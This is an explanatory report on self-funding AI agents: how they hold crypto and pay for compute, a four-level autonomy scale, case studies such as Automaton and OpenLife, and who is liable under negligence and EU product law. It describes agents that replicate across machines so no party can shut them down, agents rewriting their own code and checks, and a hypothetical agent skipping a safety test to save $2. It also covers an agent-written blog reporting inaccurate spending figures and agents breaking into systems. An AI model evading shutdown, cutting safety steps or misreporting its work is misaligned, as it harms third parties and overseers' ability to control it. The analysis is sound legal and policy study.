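# Self-funding AI agents: liability, governance and incentives

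## What a self-funding AI agent is

A self-funding AI agent is a program, built around an AI model, that controls money and can pay its running costs from what it earns, without a human sponsor adding funds. Its deployer is the person or firm that starts it and supplies its first funds. Ordinary software stops running when its owner stops paying the server bill. A self-funding agent would keep buying computing time for as long as its customers kept paying, even if its deployer went bankrupt, died or forgot about it.

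No fully working example is known. Even *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which argues that such systems are close, accepts that none yet exists in complete form. Most of the components exist, however, and together they create a legal problem. When someone suffers an injury or a loss, the law requires the person responsible to pay, but a self-funding agent can cause the loss and hold money without being a person.

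### How a program can hold and spend money

A language model only takes in text and produces text. An agent is a language model run in a loop by ordinary software. The software sends the model a goal and a record of what has happened so far, treats the reply as an instruction, carries it out (for example, by running code or sending an email), adds the result to the record and calls the model again. Each call costs money. If a company sells access to the model, the agent pays per call. If the company has published the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, the agent can run its own copy but has to rent the hardware. The loop also needs a server.

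To pay these bills, the agent needs money it can move without anyone's permission. A bank account is poorly suited to this because, as Xu (2026) points out in *The Agent Economy*, banks require a passport or a national identity number, and software has neither. Cryptocurrency requires no documents. Any person or program can generate a private key, which is a very large secret number, and compute a public key and an address from it. To send money from that address, the holder signs a short message ("move this amount to that address") with the private key. The computers that keep the currency's shared ledger, the blockchain, check the signature against the public key and record the transfer without identifying the signer. A wallet, in the narrow sense, is the software that holds the private key, and any person or program that can use the key can spend the money.

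A bank can often reverse a payment to the wrong recipient, but nobody can normally undo a blockchain payment, because there is no central operator to contact. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors of AI Harm* (Marino and Juels, 2025) mentions an agent that sent someone $450,000 worth of tokens instead of the intended tip of about $100.

Agents mostly use stablecoins because their bills are in dollars and the value of Bitcoin and similar currencies fluctuates. A stablecoin is a token that its issuer undertakes to keep at a fixed value, usually one US dollar. The two best known are USDC, issued by Circle, and USDT, issued by Tether. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, notes that these coins depend on institutions more than they appear to, because large banks hold the backing and both issuers can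 freeze tokens and do so when sanctions require it.

The last component is a way for one program to charge another. Card networks are poorly suited to small payments. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (2026) cites the standard US rate of the payment processor Stripe, 2.9 percent plus 30 cents, which makes the fee on a five-cent purchase about six times the purchase itself. One widely discussed alternative is x402, which *Towards Multi-Agent Economies* (2025) describes as an open protocol that the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase introduced and maintains. It uses code 402, "Payment Required", which has always been part of HTTP, the set of rules by which browsers and servers communicate. Hardly anyone used the code because people found it tiresome to decide whether each page was worth a few cents, but this is not a problem for a program. The program requests a resource, the server answers with code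 402 and its terms, and the program sends a signed payment, nearly always in USDC according to *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026). Model access is also sold in this or similar ways. Qu and colleagues list interfaces to language models, and some cloud services, that accept cryptocurrency.

### Spending a user's money and controlling one's own

Much of the writing about AI and payments concerns assistants that book flights on their users' cards, rather than self-funding agents. The two are easy to confuse because the same terms are used for both. *SoK* (2026), a survey of the security of agents that buy and trade, uses "digital wallet" for private keys, accounts that companies keep for customers, and payment credentials that users have lent to agents.

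The difference between an assistant with a card and a self-funding agent matters a great deal for liability. The assistant works within limits that somebody else set and can withdraw, and the cardholder gets the bill. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) recommends that all agents work this way, with spending caps, time limits, lists of approved recipients and an emergency way to revoke access. It also argues that a key giving its holder unlimited control is poorly suited to autonomous software. A self-funding agent is roughly what a deployer gets by not following this advice. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) places both on a scale from programs that only advise, through programs that make payments within fixed permissions, to programs that manage their own funds and sign transactions without human approval.

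Real arrangements can fall in between. Some wallets release money only when several keys sign. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026) describes a common one, Safe, in which the owners choose how many signatures a payment needs. If the agent holds one of three keys and a payment needs two, the agent can propose a payment but cannot make it alone. A private key is only a number, so a deployer who set up the wallet may also have kept a copy. An outsider cannot tell whether an agent has sole control of $30,000 or its deployer can also withdraw the money.

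Even an agent with sole control of a key is less autonomous than some companies selling "agentic wallets" suggest. Allen and colleagues call it a misconception that a wallet makes an agent autonomous. They argue that a wallet only automates payment, by letting a program pay without a human approving each transaction, and that an ordinary bank's systems could do the same. A wallet doesn't stop the operator from switching off the server. Their objection is fair, so a useful definition has to cover more than money.

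### The four properties and the four levels

Qu and colleagues, who work at the National University of Singapore and the University of California, Berkeley, define a self-sovereign agent as a long-lived AI system that keeps itself running on resources it obtains and budgets for itself, and that plans and acts online with no human having to stay involved. They break this down into four properties:

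- **Operational independence:** the system carries out tasks, including running programs and using online services, without a human watching in real time.
- **Resource autonomy:** it acquires, manages and spends enough money or computing credit to keep itself going without a fixed human sponsor.
- **Persistence:** it can move or copy itself between machines, so that no single party can easily shut it down.
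- **Adaptive capability:** it can change its strategies, tools or behaviour when its surroundings change.

An agent can meet this definition without being conscious or setting its own goals. Qu and colleagues assume that the developer chooses the agent's objective, such as steady revenue, and that the agent revises its methods but never the objective.

The properties arrive by degrees, and the paper arranges them in four levels.

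| Level | What the agent can do | What can still stop it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Tool-assisted | Carries out long tasks with tools, on accounts and computing that a sponsor supplies | The sponsor ends the process or withdraws the credentials |
| 2. Economically self-sustained | Holds funds, buys services and covers its costs | The host shuts down its machine, whatever its balance |
| 3. Replication-persistent | Rents new machines and copies its keys, memory and policies to them | Shutdowns that outpace new copies |
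| 4. Fully self-sovereign | Also tests and installs changes to its own code and strategy | No single party acting alone |

Self-funding begins at Level 2. A Level 2 agent is much weaker than the full definition requires, since it runs on one machine and one hosting company can shut it down. But it already raises most of the legal difficulties, because it can keep running after its deployer loses interest in it. Qu and colleagues use the term "launch-and-detach" for Level 4, where the agent's operation no longer depends on what its developer wants.

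Qu and colleagues describe three ways to handle money when an agent copies itself. Each copy may have an independent wallet and keep all it earns. All copies may instead draw on one shared wallet set up by the developer, who can cut off their funding by withdrawing the money. In the dual-wallet arrangement, each copy keeps a private balance and, above some threshold, passes part of the surplus to a wallet it shares with the developer, as a kind of tax. Qu and colleagues expect the shared and dual arrangements to come first because they pay the developer. If they are right, many early agents of this type will have a person still collecting income from them, which ought to matter to a court.

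### The break-even condition

What moves an agent from Level 1 to Level 2 is an inequality. Over some period, a day or a week perhaps, expected revenue must at least equal operating cost:

E[R] ≥ C_inf + C_tool + C_cloud + C_tx + C_retry

R is revenue, and E[R] is its average over possible outcomes. The C terms are costs: C_inf for running the model (inference), C_tool for outside tools and paid interfaces, C_cloud for renting servers and storage, C_tx for cryptocurrency transaction fees, and C_retry for failed attempts.

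The cost of retries is easy to underestimate. Suppose each attempt at a job costs $2 in model calls, and the agent succeeds once in four attempts. A finished job then costs $8 on average, of which $6 goes on failed attempts. Improving the success rate can lower the agent's cost per finished job as much as a large cut in the price of the model.

Because the revenue in the formula is an average, an agent can satisfy the condition and still run out of money in a bad month, so it needs a reserve. An agent that spends $90 a day and has $30,000 in reserve could keep running for 333 days without a customer.

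The formula also has no term for harm to other people. It counts what the agent must pay to keep running, which doesn't include a stranger's loss unless a court, a host or some other party makes the agent pay for it. An agent that saves $5 a day by skipping its checks gets closer to breaking even, or further past it, even if skipping them costs other people far more.

### Control of a key and ownership of the money

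To say that an agent "has" $30,000 is to say something about a key. Whether anyone owns the $30,000 is a separate matter.

UNIDROIT (2023), an intergovernmental body in Rome that drafts model rules of private law, defines factual control of a digital asset in its Principles on Digital Assets and Private Law, adopted in May 2023. Control consists of the ability to obtain substantially all the benefit of the asset, the exclusive ability to prevent others from obtaining it, and the exclusive ability to transfer these abilities to another person. These abilities are matters of fact, not legal rights, so a thief who copies a key and moves the coins to a new address has all three but no right to the money. A program that alone can sign for an address nearly meets this definition, although the phrase "another person" implies that whoever has control is already a person.

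The Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025 became law in England on 2 December 2025. The Law Commission's *The Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025 has received Royal Assent* explains that English law traditionally recognised two kinds of personal property, things one can possess and rights one can enforce in court, and that crypto-tokens are neither. Under the Act, this no longer prevents them from being property, and judges will work out the details. Software that holds the key to a wallet can control the tokens in it but can't own them, because the law doesn't allow software to own property. The money in a self-funding agent's wallet may belong to its deployer or to somebody else with a claim on it, and the blockchain doesn't show which.

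### Some legal terms

A *legal person* is anything the law allows to own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. Both human beings, whom lawyers call natural persons, and companies qualify. Most companies have *limited liability*, which means that if the company cannot pay its debts, its shareholders lose what they invested, but creditors normally cannot take the shareholders' homes and savings.

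*Tort* is the branch of law under which one party must compensate another for a wrong, whether or not they have a contract. It applies, for example, when an accident injures a stranger. The most common tort is *negligence*, in which the victim must show that the defendant owed a duty to take care, fell short of what a reasonable person would have done, and thereby caused the damage. Under *strict liability*, the victim must prove the harm and its cause but not carelessness. Many countries apply this rule to makers of defective products. *Vicarious liability* makes one person liable for a wrong that someone else committed on their behalf. The usual case is an employer whose driver runs someone over while making deliveries. The employer is liable even if it hired and trained the driver with great care.

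All of these rules attach liability to persons. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of judges and lawyers that publishes statements on how English law applies to new technology, has drafted one on harm from AI. Its premise, according to Bird & Bird's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce publishes consultation on its Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms*, is that AI has no legal personality in English law, so responsibility must rest with legal persons, mainly through negligence. Pinsent Masons, another law firm, reports that the taskforce also observed that liability typically falls on whoever caused the harm by a voluntary act or failure to act. With autonomous software it can be hard to say who that was. The result may be "liability gaps", cases in which no natural or legal person is liable for what an AI system did. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, warned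 of these gaps in a discussion paper of July 2025, according to Legal Cheek's *Should AI be given legal personhood?* (2025).

### A hypothetical accident

A hypothetical agent maintains websites for small businesses, installing updates, repairing broken pages and renewing security certificates. Its customers pay it a total of $120 a day in stablecoins, and it spends $90: $55 on model calls, $8 on tools, $12 on servers, $1 on transaction fees and $14 on failed attempts. That leaves $30 a day, and over the years its wallet has reached $30,000.

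The agent has an update to install on a customer's site. It would normally test the update on a copy of the site first, but this time it skips the test, which saves about $2 in model calls. The update is faulty and destroys the records of another company whose data is on the same server. That company, which loses $500,000, has never heard of the agent and has no contract with it or its customer. This example assumes that courts compensate this kind of loss and that a human contractor who skipped the same test would have been careless.

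In variant A the deployer is a known firm that can be sued and could easily pay the whole $500,000. But it launched the agent three years ago, never told it to skip trials, and has not looked at it since last spring. The uncertain step is *attribution*, by which the law treats the agent's act as a person's act or responsibility.

In Variant B, the firm still exists but is bankrupt. Even if the victim proves that the firm is fully responsible, the judgment will be worth very little because the firm is *judgment-proof*, meaning it has too few assets within reach to pay the damages. The wallet could cover at most 6 percent of the loss, and if the coins belong to the firm, the firm's other creditors will want them too. The victim may have to bear the remaining $470,000, or it may fall on others, such as the businesses that supplied the agent's model and server.

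In variant C, nobody knows who the deployer is, and the agent runs as four copies, each on its own rented machine with its own key and $7,500. One copy installed the update. The other three run the same code on the same model and might well have done the same thing that night. The victim has no known person to claim against, and must first establish whether the copies count as one agent with $30,000 or four agents with $7,500 each, three of which have harmed no one.

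## How far existing agents support themselves

Several projects claim, or are reputed, to have built an agent that covers its own costs, like the website agent in the hypothetical accident. None of these agents is known to have covered all its running costs from paid work, though some have received a good deal of money from other sources. The source matters because customers may keep paying as long as the work is good, whereas a gift arrives once and a speculative token brings in money only while people want to buy it.

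### Fortunes from tokens and gifts

Truth Terminal is the best-known example of a rich AI. Andy Ayrey, an artist and researcher in New Zealand, put the chatbot on the social network X in 2024. That summer the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen gave Truth Terminal $50,000 in Bitcoin. In October somebody created a memecoin called GOAT, a token with no business behind it whose price depends on attention. Truth Terminal promoted GOAT, and people sent some to a wallet that Ayrey kept for the chatbot. Within weeks the holdings were worth more than $1 million on paper.

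Ayrey controlled Truth Terminal's wallet, kept the chatbot running and vetted its posts. He later set out to create a non-profit, the Truth Collective, to hold its assets. Qu and colleagues count Truth Terminal as a partial form of self-sovereign agent. On these facts, however, it belongs at Level 1, the lowest of their four levels, because one person could withdraw everything it ran on.

One research project gives each of its agents an allowance of $15 a day. At that rate, the $50,000 gift would fund an agent for about nine years. The agent wouldn't be self-funding, since it would earn nothing, but it could outlast its deployer just as a self-funding agent could, and anyone it harmed would face much the same difficulties.

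Spore.fun, which the computing network Phala launched in 2024, removes human control of an agent's wallet. Its agents run in trusted execution environments, sealed areas of a processor whose contents even the machine's owner cannot read. An agent can therefore hold a private key that no person has seen. The agents issue tokens, trade, and post on social media to attract buyers. Under the platform's rules, only an AI may create new agents, and an unsuccessful agent has to destroy itself. People still influence the agents by trading the tokens, replying on social media and voting on proposals to change the agents' "DNA".

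In principle, these agents go well beyond Truth Terminal, since they control money (Level 2) and produce offspring (Level 3). Their weak point is income. Qu and colleagues observe that most agents of this kind depend on a single source, typically issuing memecoins, which a change in one platform's policy can cut off. The owner of a sealed machine can also switch it off, even without being able to read the key inside.

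### Automaton and its constitution

Conway Research's *Automaton*, which Sigil Wen released in February 2026, is open-source software for starting agents that have to pay for their own computing. On its first run, the program generates a wallet on the Ethereum blockchain, uses it to register for computing services, and starts work on a "genesis prompt", an instruction from whoever launched it. The agent can then rewrite its own code. If it does well, it can rent another machine, fund a new wallet and start a child agent there.

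The software sorts each automaton into one of four "survival tiers" according to its balance of computing credits. In the normal tier, the automaton uses the most capable models. When credits run low, it switches to a cheaper model and drops inessential tasks. In the critical tier, it makes as few model calls as possible and looks for any way to bring in revenue. It stops when its credits reach zero. As a result, the automaton least able to pay for damage to other people also runs on the weakest model.

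Each automaton carries a written constitution of three laws, which it passes to its children:

- **Law I** forbids harm, including financial harm. If the agent is unsure whether an action is harmful, it should not act. This law ranks above the agent's survival.
- **Law II** requires the agent to earn its living through honest work that others pay for voluntarily, and rules out spam and scams.
- **Law III** forbids deception and gives the creator full rights to audit the agent, but also tells the agent to guard its reasoning and strategy against manipulation and that it owes strangers nothing.

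In the hypothetical accident, an agent that followed Law I would probably have tested the update or not installed it. But the constitution is a text that a language model has to interpret, and no outside body enforces it. COAI Research's *When AI Earns Its Own Existence* argues that words such as "harm" and "genuine value" need judgment, and that any system able to apply them can also interpret them in its own favour. The automaton cannot edit the constitution file, but the software that protects the file is part of a program it can otherwise rewrite. COAI Research relies on argument and earlier work on deception in language models, did not test any automaton, and accepts that current versions probably can't do serious harm. Law III also creates a practical problem for the victim of an accident, who is a stranger to the agent and, unlike the creator, has no right to read its logs.

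Conway Research describes Automaton as the first AI that can earn its own existence, but the evidence of actual earnings is thin. *Sigil Wen's Web 4.0* (2026), TBPN Digest's summary of an interview with Wen, reports his claim that thousands of automatons were already running. It also reports that he was loading server credits himself, $1,000 at a time, that the agents used them up within minutes, and that he had reached the limit on his personal credit cards. He was vague about which agents made money, arguing that a trader with a profitable strategy keeps it secret. That may justify hiding the strategy, but he could have published total revenue and costs without revealing it.

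The software makes it easy for humans to fund agents, since creators can top up an agent's credits with a command. It also ties agents to particular suppliers. Automatons run on Conway Cloud, which Wen was expanding by buying servers. Conway Cloud also sells them access to other companies' models, such as Claude and GPT. If Conway closed, or those companies refused to deal with it, even an automaton with money would need to find another host and another model. According to TBPN Digest, Conway had no announced funding or corporate entity at the time of the interview.

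Automaton doesn't fit the four levels neatly. It can copy itself, which belongs to Level 3, and change its own code, which belongs to Level 4, but nobody has shown that it meets the break-even condition for Level 2. If a child agent doesn't break even, it adds costs that someone else has to pay.

### Six agents with $600 each

In 2026, a story circulated widely about an agent that supported itself. Enterprise DNA's *The abandoned agent that's still alive and self-employed, five months later* gives the usual version, but it relies on a single thread on X and advises readers to treat the details carefully. In this version, Japanese researchers gave six agents $600 each, with no instructions or supervision. Five ran out of money and shut down, while the sixth, called sami, kept going by looking for paid work and selling books.

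*OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026), the researchers' own account of about twelve weeks of the project up to mid-June 2026, is quite different. The researchers did start with a fixed balance of $600 and a rule that an agent would stop when the money ran out. But no agent, including sami, earned enough to support itself before then, and from 9 May the researchers kept the agents running with what they call a basic income of $15 a day. Five of the agents may have stopped since June, but if sami was the only one left, its earnings up to mid-June cannot explain why.

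Masumori and colleagues also helped the agents by creating accounts for them, repairing failures and installing changes that the agents requested. In late April they rewrote the agents' standing instructions. The original instructions, which came with the OpenClaw software they had built the project on, described a personal assistant with no independent goals and barred it from pursuing self-preservation. The new ones described "artificial life, living in the real world". Unprompted activity rose steeply afterwards, but the researchers made several changes during the run and say they can't separate the effects.

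Some of the spending was wasted. Early on, the software woke sami every five minutes, including dozens of times overnight, at a few cents per call. Most of a day's budget went on waking the agent only for it to go back to sleep. The researchers fixed this by waking it less often.

Raising the agent's income was harder. According to a post on its blog, samiopenlife's *79 Days, $2,370 Spent, $50 Earned*, one website banned its account, another suspended it, a third limited how often it could post, a marketplace for AI agents rejected all its bids, and another marketplace had no work to offer. Masumori and colleagues describe the same obstacles more generally, noting that phone verification, CAPTCHAs (puzzles meant to keep programs out) and sign-up rules are all designed for human users.

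The figures in the post's title may be unreliable, because a language model wrote them. $2,370 is exactly 79 times $30, the daily budget the post gives, so it appears to be calculated from the budget and not from recorded spending. Another post, sami's *the paper got rejected here is what it cost* (2026), gives the same total for day 75, four days earlier. Masumori and colleagues' figures imply that sami's funding came to roughly $1,100 by day 79, counting the original $600 plus $15 a day for just over a month.

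The $50 is also uncertain. The blog attributes it to one contract in the second week, for a small program for an unnamed early client. But Masumori and colleagues date the first income that an agent earned on its own, outside any task they had assigned, to day 85, when a stranger paid $5 for sami's book *Living AI: 20 Essays*. Perhaps the earlier client had some connection with the project. The post *Day 6*, by sami openlife, announces that the agent has joined Their Inc., which is also one of Masumori's affiliations, but no post identifies Their Inc. as the client.

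Either way, the sums are tiny. Fifty dollars over 79 days is 63 cents a day, compared with $120 for the agent in the hypothetical accident. To cover a $15 allowance from the book alone, sami would have to sell three copies every day, before fees. All six agents belong at Level 1. Masumori and colleagues meter their agents' resources, can halt any of them, and say that the agents do not yet sustain themselves.

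### What agents can earn from work

One project's failure might reflect its design or the models it used, so a broader measure of how well AI does paid work is useful. The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale Labs, tests AI on real freelance jobs such as 3D design, architecture, video, audio and data analysis. Its 240 projects came from 358 freelancers on Upwork, according to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. Each project includes the client's brief, the input files and the work that a professional delivered. Human evaluators compare the AI's work with the professional's, and the automation rate is the share of projects on which a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least equally good.

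When the index appeared in 2025, the best agent reached 2.5 percent. Less than eight months later, Anthropic's Fable 5 reached 15.8 percent, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. (The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives 16.1 percent.) Opus 4.8 reached 8.3 percent and GPT-5.5 reached 6.3 percent. Models released since then may well do better. But *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee.

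The 240 projects were worth $143,991 in all, or about $600 each. If an agent attempted them at random and succeeded 15.8 percent of the time regardless of price, it would earn an average of roughly $95 per attempt. At 2.5 percent, the average would have been $15. Half the projects were worth $200 or less, and at $200 an attempt would bring in only $32 on average. The Center for AI Safety allowed Fable 5 up to $150 per project, a cap it chose so that most attempts would finish below it. At 15.8 percent, the agent could therefore make or lose money overall, depending on what its attempts cost.

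An agent could do better by taking only the jobs it's good at. Qu and colleagues answer the objection that self-funding is too difficult by arguing that an agent needs to be profitable only in some narrow line of work, or for some of the time. But to choose the right jobs, an agent has to recognise when its work is good enough, and the Center for AI Safety found that agents tend to be too optimistic about their own output. Results improved when a second agent criticised the work before delivery, but even a purpose-built AI judge accepted nearly three times as many of GPT-5.5's projects as the human evaluators did.

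The index also leaves out finding a customer, which was the hardest step for sami. Every project comes with a client who has already decided what to buy, and Scale Labs excluded jobs that needed direct contact with the client. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, expect progress on this benchmark and two others to accompany real usefulness, but they argue that the tasks are so self-contained that even a high score wouldn't show that AI can do a whole job. Masumori and colleagues found that a model that competently solved a problem they set was much weaker at finding problems whose solution would help it keep running.

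In Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs had a Claude model run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. The model chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers, who were mostly Anthropic employees, while people from Andon Labs did the physical work. The shop lost money. Customers talked the model into discounts, and it sold metal cubes for less than they had cost. In a second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, newer models had better tools for tracking costs and stock, and a second AI acted as chief executive. Loss-making weeks became rare. This is evidence that an agent can trade at a profit, but not that it can support itself, because the companies supplied the premises, the labour and the model.

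In AI Village, a project that sets several AI models open-ended goals in public, agents raised about $2,000 for charity with help from people in the chat. When the chat was closed to humans, they made $200 selling their own merchandise, often to people who followed the project. Qu and colleagues also cite a developer's report that his agent published over 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week, or about $28 a day. The model company MiniMax advertises running costs of about a dollar an hour, or $24 a day. These figures come from different systems, and the developer's is his own claim about a single week, but they suggest that a cheap agent with a steady market may be close to breaking even.

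### The human support that remains

The table shows where the money came from in the main cases. The levels are judgments based on the evidence above, not the projects' own claims.

| System | Who controls the money | Income from work | Other support | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth Terminal | Ayrey | None known | $50,000 gift, donated memecoins | 1 |
| Spore.fun | The agents, in sealed hardware | None known | Token sales to speculators | Parts of 2 and 3 |
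| Automaton | Each agent's program | Claimed, no accounts | Creators' deposits, Wen's server credits | 1, with parts of 3 and 4 |
| OpenLife (sami) | The researchers meter its budget | $5, plus a reported $50 | $600, then $15 a day | 1 |
| Project Vend | Anthropic and Andon Labs | Shop sales | Model, premises and labour | 1 |

Gifts and novelty may account for more of agents' income than the table shows. The person who bought sami's book may have wanted to read the essays or to support an unusual experiment. Once such agents become common, an agent can't expect many customers to buy for the second reason.

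This dependence on people helps anyone an agent harms. A victim can look for the people who top up the agent's wallet, open its accounts and repair its software, and in most of these cases their names are public. The legal problems are harder when an agent can operate without them.

An agent may survive only because its reserve has not run out, so showing that it supports itself would require a complete set of accounts. These would start with the opening balance, separate sales from gifts and token trading, and include costs that somebody else normally absorbs, such as free hosting or a programmer's time. They would also have to cover a period long enough that the opening balance couldn't explain the result.

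A public blockchain helps, since anyone can see each payment into a known wallet. But a deployer can send money from a new address that looks like a customer's, so an outsider would also want invoices, delivered work and some assurance that the buyers were unconnected to the project. A project seeking money on Manifund, a funding website, proposes to run ten agents on ten different models for up to six months and publish every decision, transaction and balance change. That would be much better evidence than exists now, though it still wouldn't show who controlled the paying addresses.

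The remaining test is whether an agent can keep running after its deployer gives up every copy of the key and stops paying its bills, repairing it and approving its actions. The agent would have to renew its own server, replace any account it lost and find new customers when the old ones left.

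## Who answers for the agent's acts under present law

No court is known to have decided who pays when a self-funding agent harms a stranger. A court facing the question today would mostly apply the older doctrines of negligence, product liability, agency and partnership. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), a law firm's guide to the American position, finds no federal statute on liability for AI agents. It lists the people and companies usually behind an agent: the developer of the model, the vendor that made it into a product, the business that gave the agent a task, and the employee who switched it on. If the agent has issued tokens, their holders may belong on the list too.

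Each doctrine links a person to the harm through something that person did, made, controlled or owned. In the hypothetical accident, the agent skipped a $2 test of an update, which then destroyed another company's records. No human had told the agent to skip the test, and by then no human was paying attention.

### Negligence

To succeed in a negligence claim, a victim must show that a person owed a duty of care and carelessly breached it, and that damage resulted. Keith (2026), in *Panel*, reports that Aaron Rieke, a former Federal Trade Commission official, argued at an event in Congress that the law would focus on the company's conduct and not treat the model as the responsible party. A program owes nobody a duty, so showing that the agent behaved as a careless contractor would isn't enough. The victim must identify something that the deployer or a supplier carelessly did or failed to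 do.

In variant A, where the deployer is a known and solvent firm, the victim could start with the launch three years ago, when the firm let a language model change live websites. The firm could have added a few lines of ordinary code to block any update until a test had run, which would have prevented the model from skipping the test to save $2. The victim could also point out that nobody had looked at the agent since last spring.

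Causation is harder to prove for those months. If the agent had never skipped a test before the night of the accident, a monthly inspection would have found nothing wrong, so the firm's failure to inspect made no difference. If the logs show that the agent had skipped one test in ten since June, an inspection would probably have found the problem. The outcome could easily depend on whether anybody kept the logs.

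If the firm no longer held a copy of the key or a password to the server, it could not have supervised the agent, so its recent inattention would not be a breach. The victim would instead have to argue that the firm was careless to release an agent that nobody could stop. The firm's lack of control strengthens that claim, but the victim would still have to show that a reasonable firm would have foreseen this kind of harm three years earlier.

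Foreseeability gets easier to prove with each incident that makes the news. Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, quotes the lawyer Elimu Kajunju, who argues that only the company behind the first hack by AI agents could claim not to have known that its agents might do this. Kajunju was discussing criminal law, but the reasoning carries over to negligence. That reasoning would help the victim less in this case, because a skipped test is a much more ordinary failure than a break-in, and a deployer can say that it was focused on other risks.

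In California, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI cannot defend a civil case by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. This rule comes from AB 316, which became law on 13 October 2025 and is now section 1714.46 of the Civil Code. Its past tense fits a deployer who is no longer involved with the agent. But the law firm Jones Walker stresses in an analysis on Mondaq that the statute is narrow. It creates no strict liability, and defendants can still contest causation, foreseeability and the victim's share of the blame. The firm in variant A could not defend itself by saying that the agent decided to skip the test, but it could still argue that it had no reason to expect this and that monthly checks wouldn't have prevented it.

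Variant B leaves the analysis of the deployer unchanged, but the deployer is bankrupt, so the victim would seek compensation from the suppliers. A model provider would have a decent argument that it only received and returned text, and that the deployer decided to let the model alter live websites without a safeguard. The provider's contract is a weaker defence. According to Dickinson Wright, one large provider's updated terms make the business customer "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes, but the victim never agreed to those terms. They may let the provider recover what it pays the victim from the deployer, but that right is worth little when the deployer is bankrupt. A provider that has published the model's weights may not know that the agent exists.

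Two pending lawsuits against OpenAI may show how far courts will go in holding developers liable. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, a non-profit, is suing under California's computer-access and unfair-competition laws over break-ins by OpenAI's agents, and Florida's attorney general is suing both the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman. But in the break-ins, OpenAI was running its own agents on its own systems, so even a complete victory for the plaintiffs would do little to clarify the liability of a provider whose model someone else deployed.

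In variant C, the victim cannot name the deployer, so the negligence claim against the deployer fails before a court considers its merits. The victim can sue only the suppliers.

### Product liability

If nobody was watching the agent, a claim that doesn't depend on carelessness would suit the case better. Strict product liability offers one, although Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) explains that the victim still has to prove that a defect in the product caused the damage. Courts and lawyers long disputed whether software was a product. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which replaces rules from 1985, now treats it as one.

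A recital to the Directive (reproduced by Lexaris) treats software as a product, whether it is stored on a device or runs in the cloud, and the developer of an AI system as its manufacturer. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) applies this to agents. It classes a firm that develops an agent, or sells one under its own brand, as a manufacturer, which cannot use a contract clause to escape a victim's claim.

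The new EU Product Liability Directive covers products that reach the market or enter service from 9 December 2026, so an agent launched three years ago would remain under the old rules. The directive also needs national legislation, because a private claimant generally cannot enforce a directive directly against a private company. About two months before the deadline, Eversheds Sutherland found that Hungary and Croatia had finished, 12 more countries were under way and 13 showed no significant progress. Germany followed on 27 October. On 4 December, Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported that Ireland had still published no draft law, although the responsible department said it would meet the deadline.

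None of this helps the victim of the hypothetical accident, a company that lost business records. Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) explains that only natural persons can claim, and that the rules don't cover purely financial loss or property that the owner uses exclusively for professional purposes. If the faulty update had instead wiped a family's photographs from the same server, the family could claim compensation, including the cost of restoring the files.

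The family's claim would be harder if the firm had lost control of the agent. A manufacturer can normally defend itself by showing that the defect arose after the product left its hands. Article 11(2) of the Directive removes this defence where the defect comes from software or updates within the manufacturer's control, and Matheson notes that a product stays within that control while the manufacturer can still supply updates, directly or through someone else. The firm in variant A can probably still supply updates, and so couldn't use the defence. A deployer who has lost all access, and whose agent has been rewriting its own code, could argue that the defect arose after launch, through changes that nobody at the firm made or could prevent.

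The family could reasonably argue that a program able to rewrite itself into something dangerous was defective on the day it launched. Eversheds Sutherland confirms that courts will consider a product's ability to keep learning when they decide whether it was as safe as people were entitled to expect. But the family would need expert evidence about code that may no longer exist in its original form.

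A similar problem affects claims against the model provider. The Directive also makes the manufacturer of a defective component liable, provided the component was integrated into the product within the main manufacturer's control. A model that the deployer chose easily meets this condition. But an agent built on Automaton switches to a cheaper model when its money runs low, so the deployer may never have approved, or even heard of, the model that produced the error.

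The Directive does not cover free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, although a company that builds such software into a commercial product may be liable for it. Anyone can download Automaton's code without charge, but Conway Research sells computing to the agents that run on it. Whether those sales make the supply of the code commercial will remain open to dispute until a court decides.

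Evidence rules favour the claimant. A court can order a defendant to disclose documents once the claim looks plausible, and can presume a defect if the defendant refuses. It can also presume a defect or a causal link where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, though Finland and Sweden have dropped the word "excessive". According to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026), German courts will also be able to order disclosure from third parties, including suppliers and software providers. A model provider's record of calls might show when the agent stopped testing. However, a claimant can ask for such records only after suing somebody, and the court doesn't presume a defect if a third party refuses.

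In variant C, where the deployer is unknown, one provision could help if the agent was sold through an intermediary. Distributors, and some online platforms, become liable themselves if they fail to name their supplier or a responsible business in the EU within a month. A marketplace that had sold the agent would have to identify the seller or be liable in its place. Someone who builds and runs their own agent doesn't need a distributor, so the provision wouldn't help in that case.

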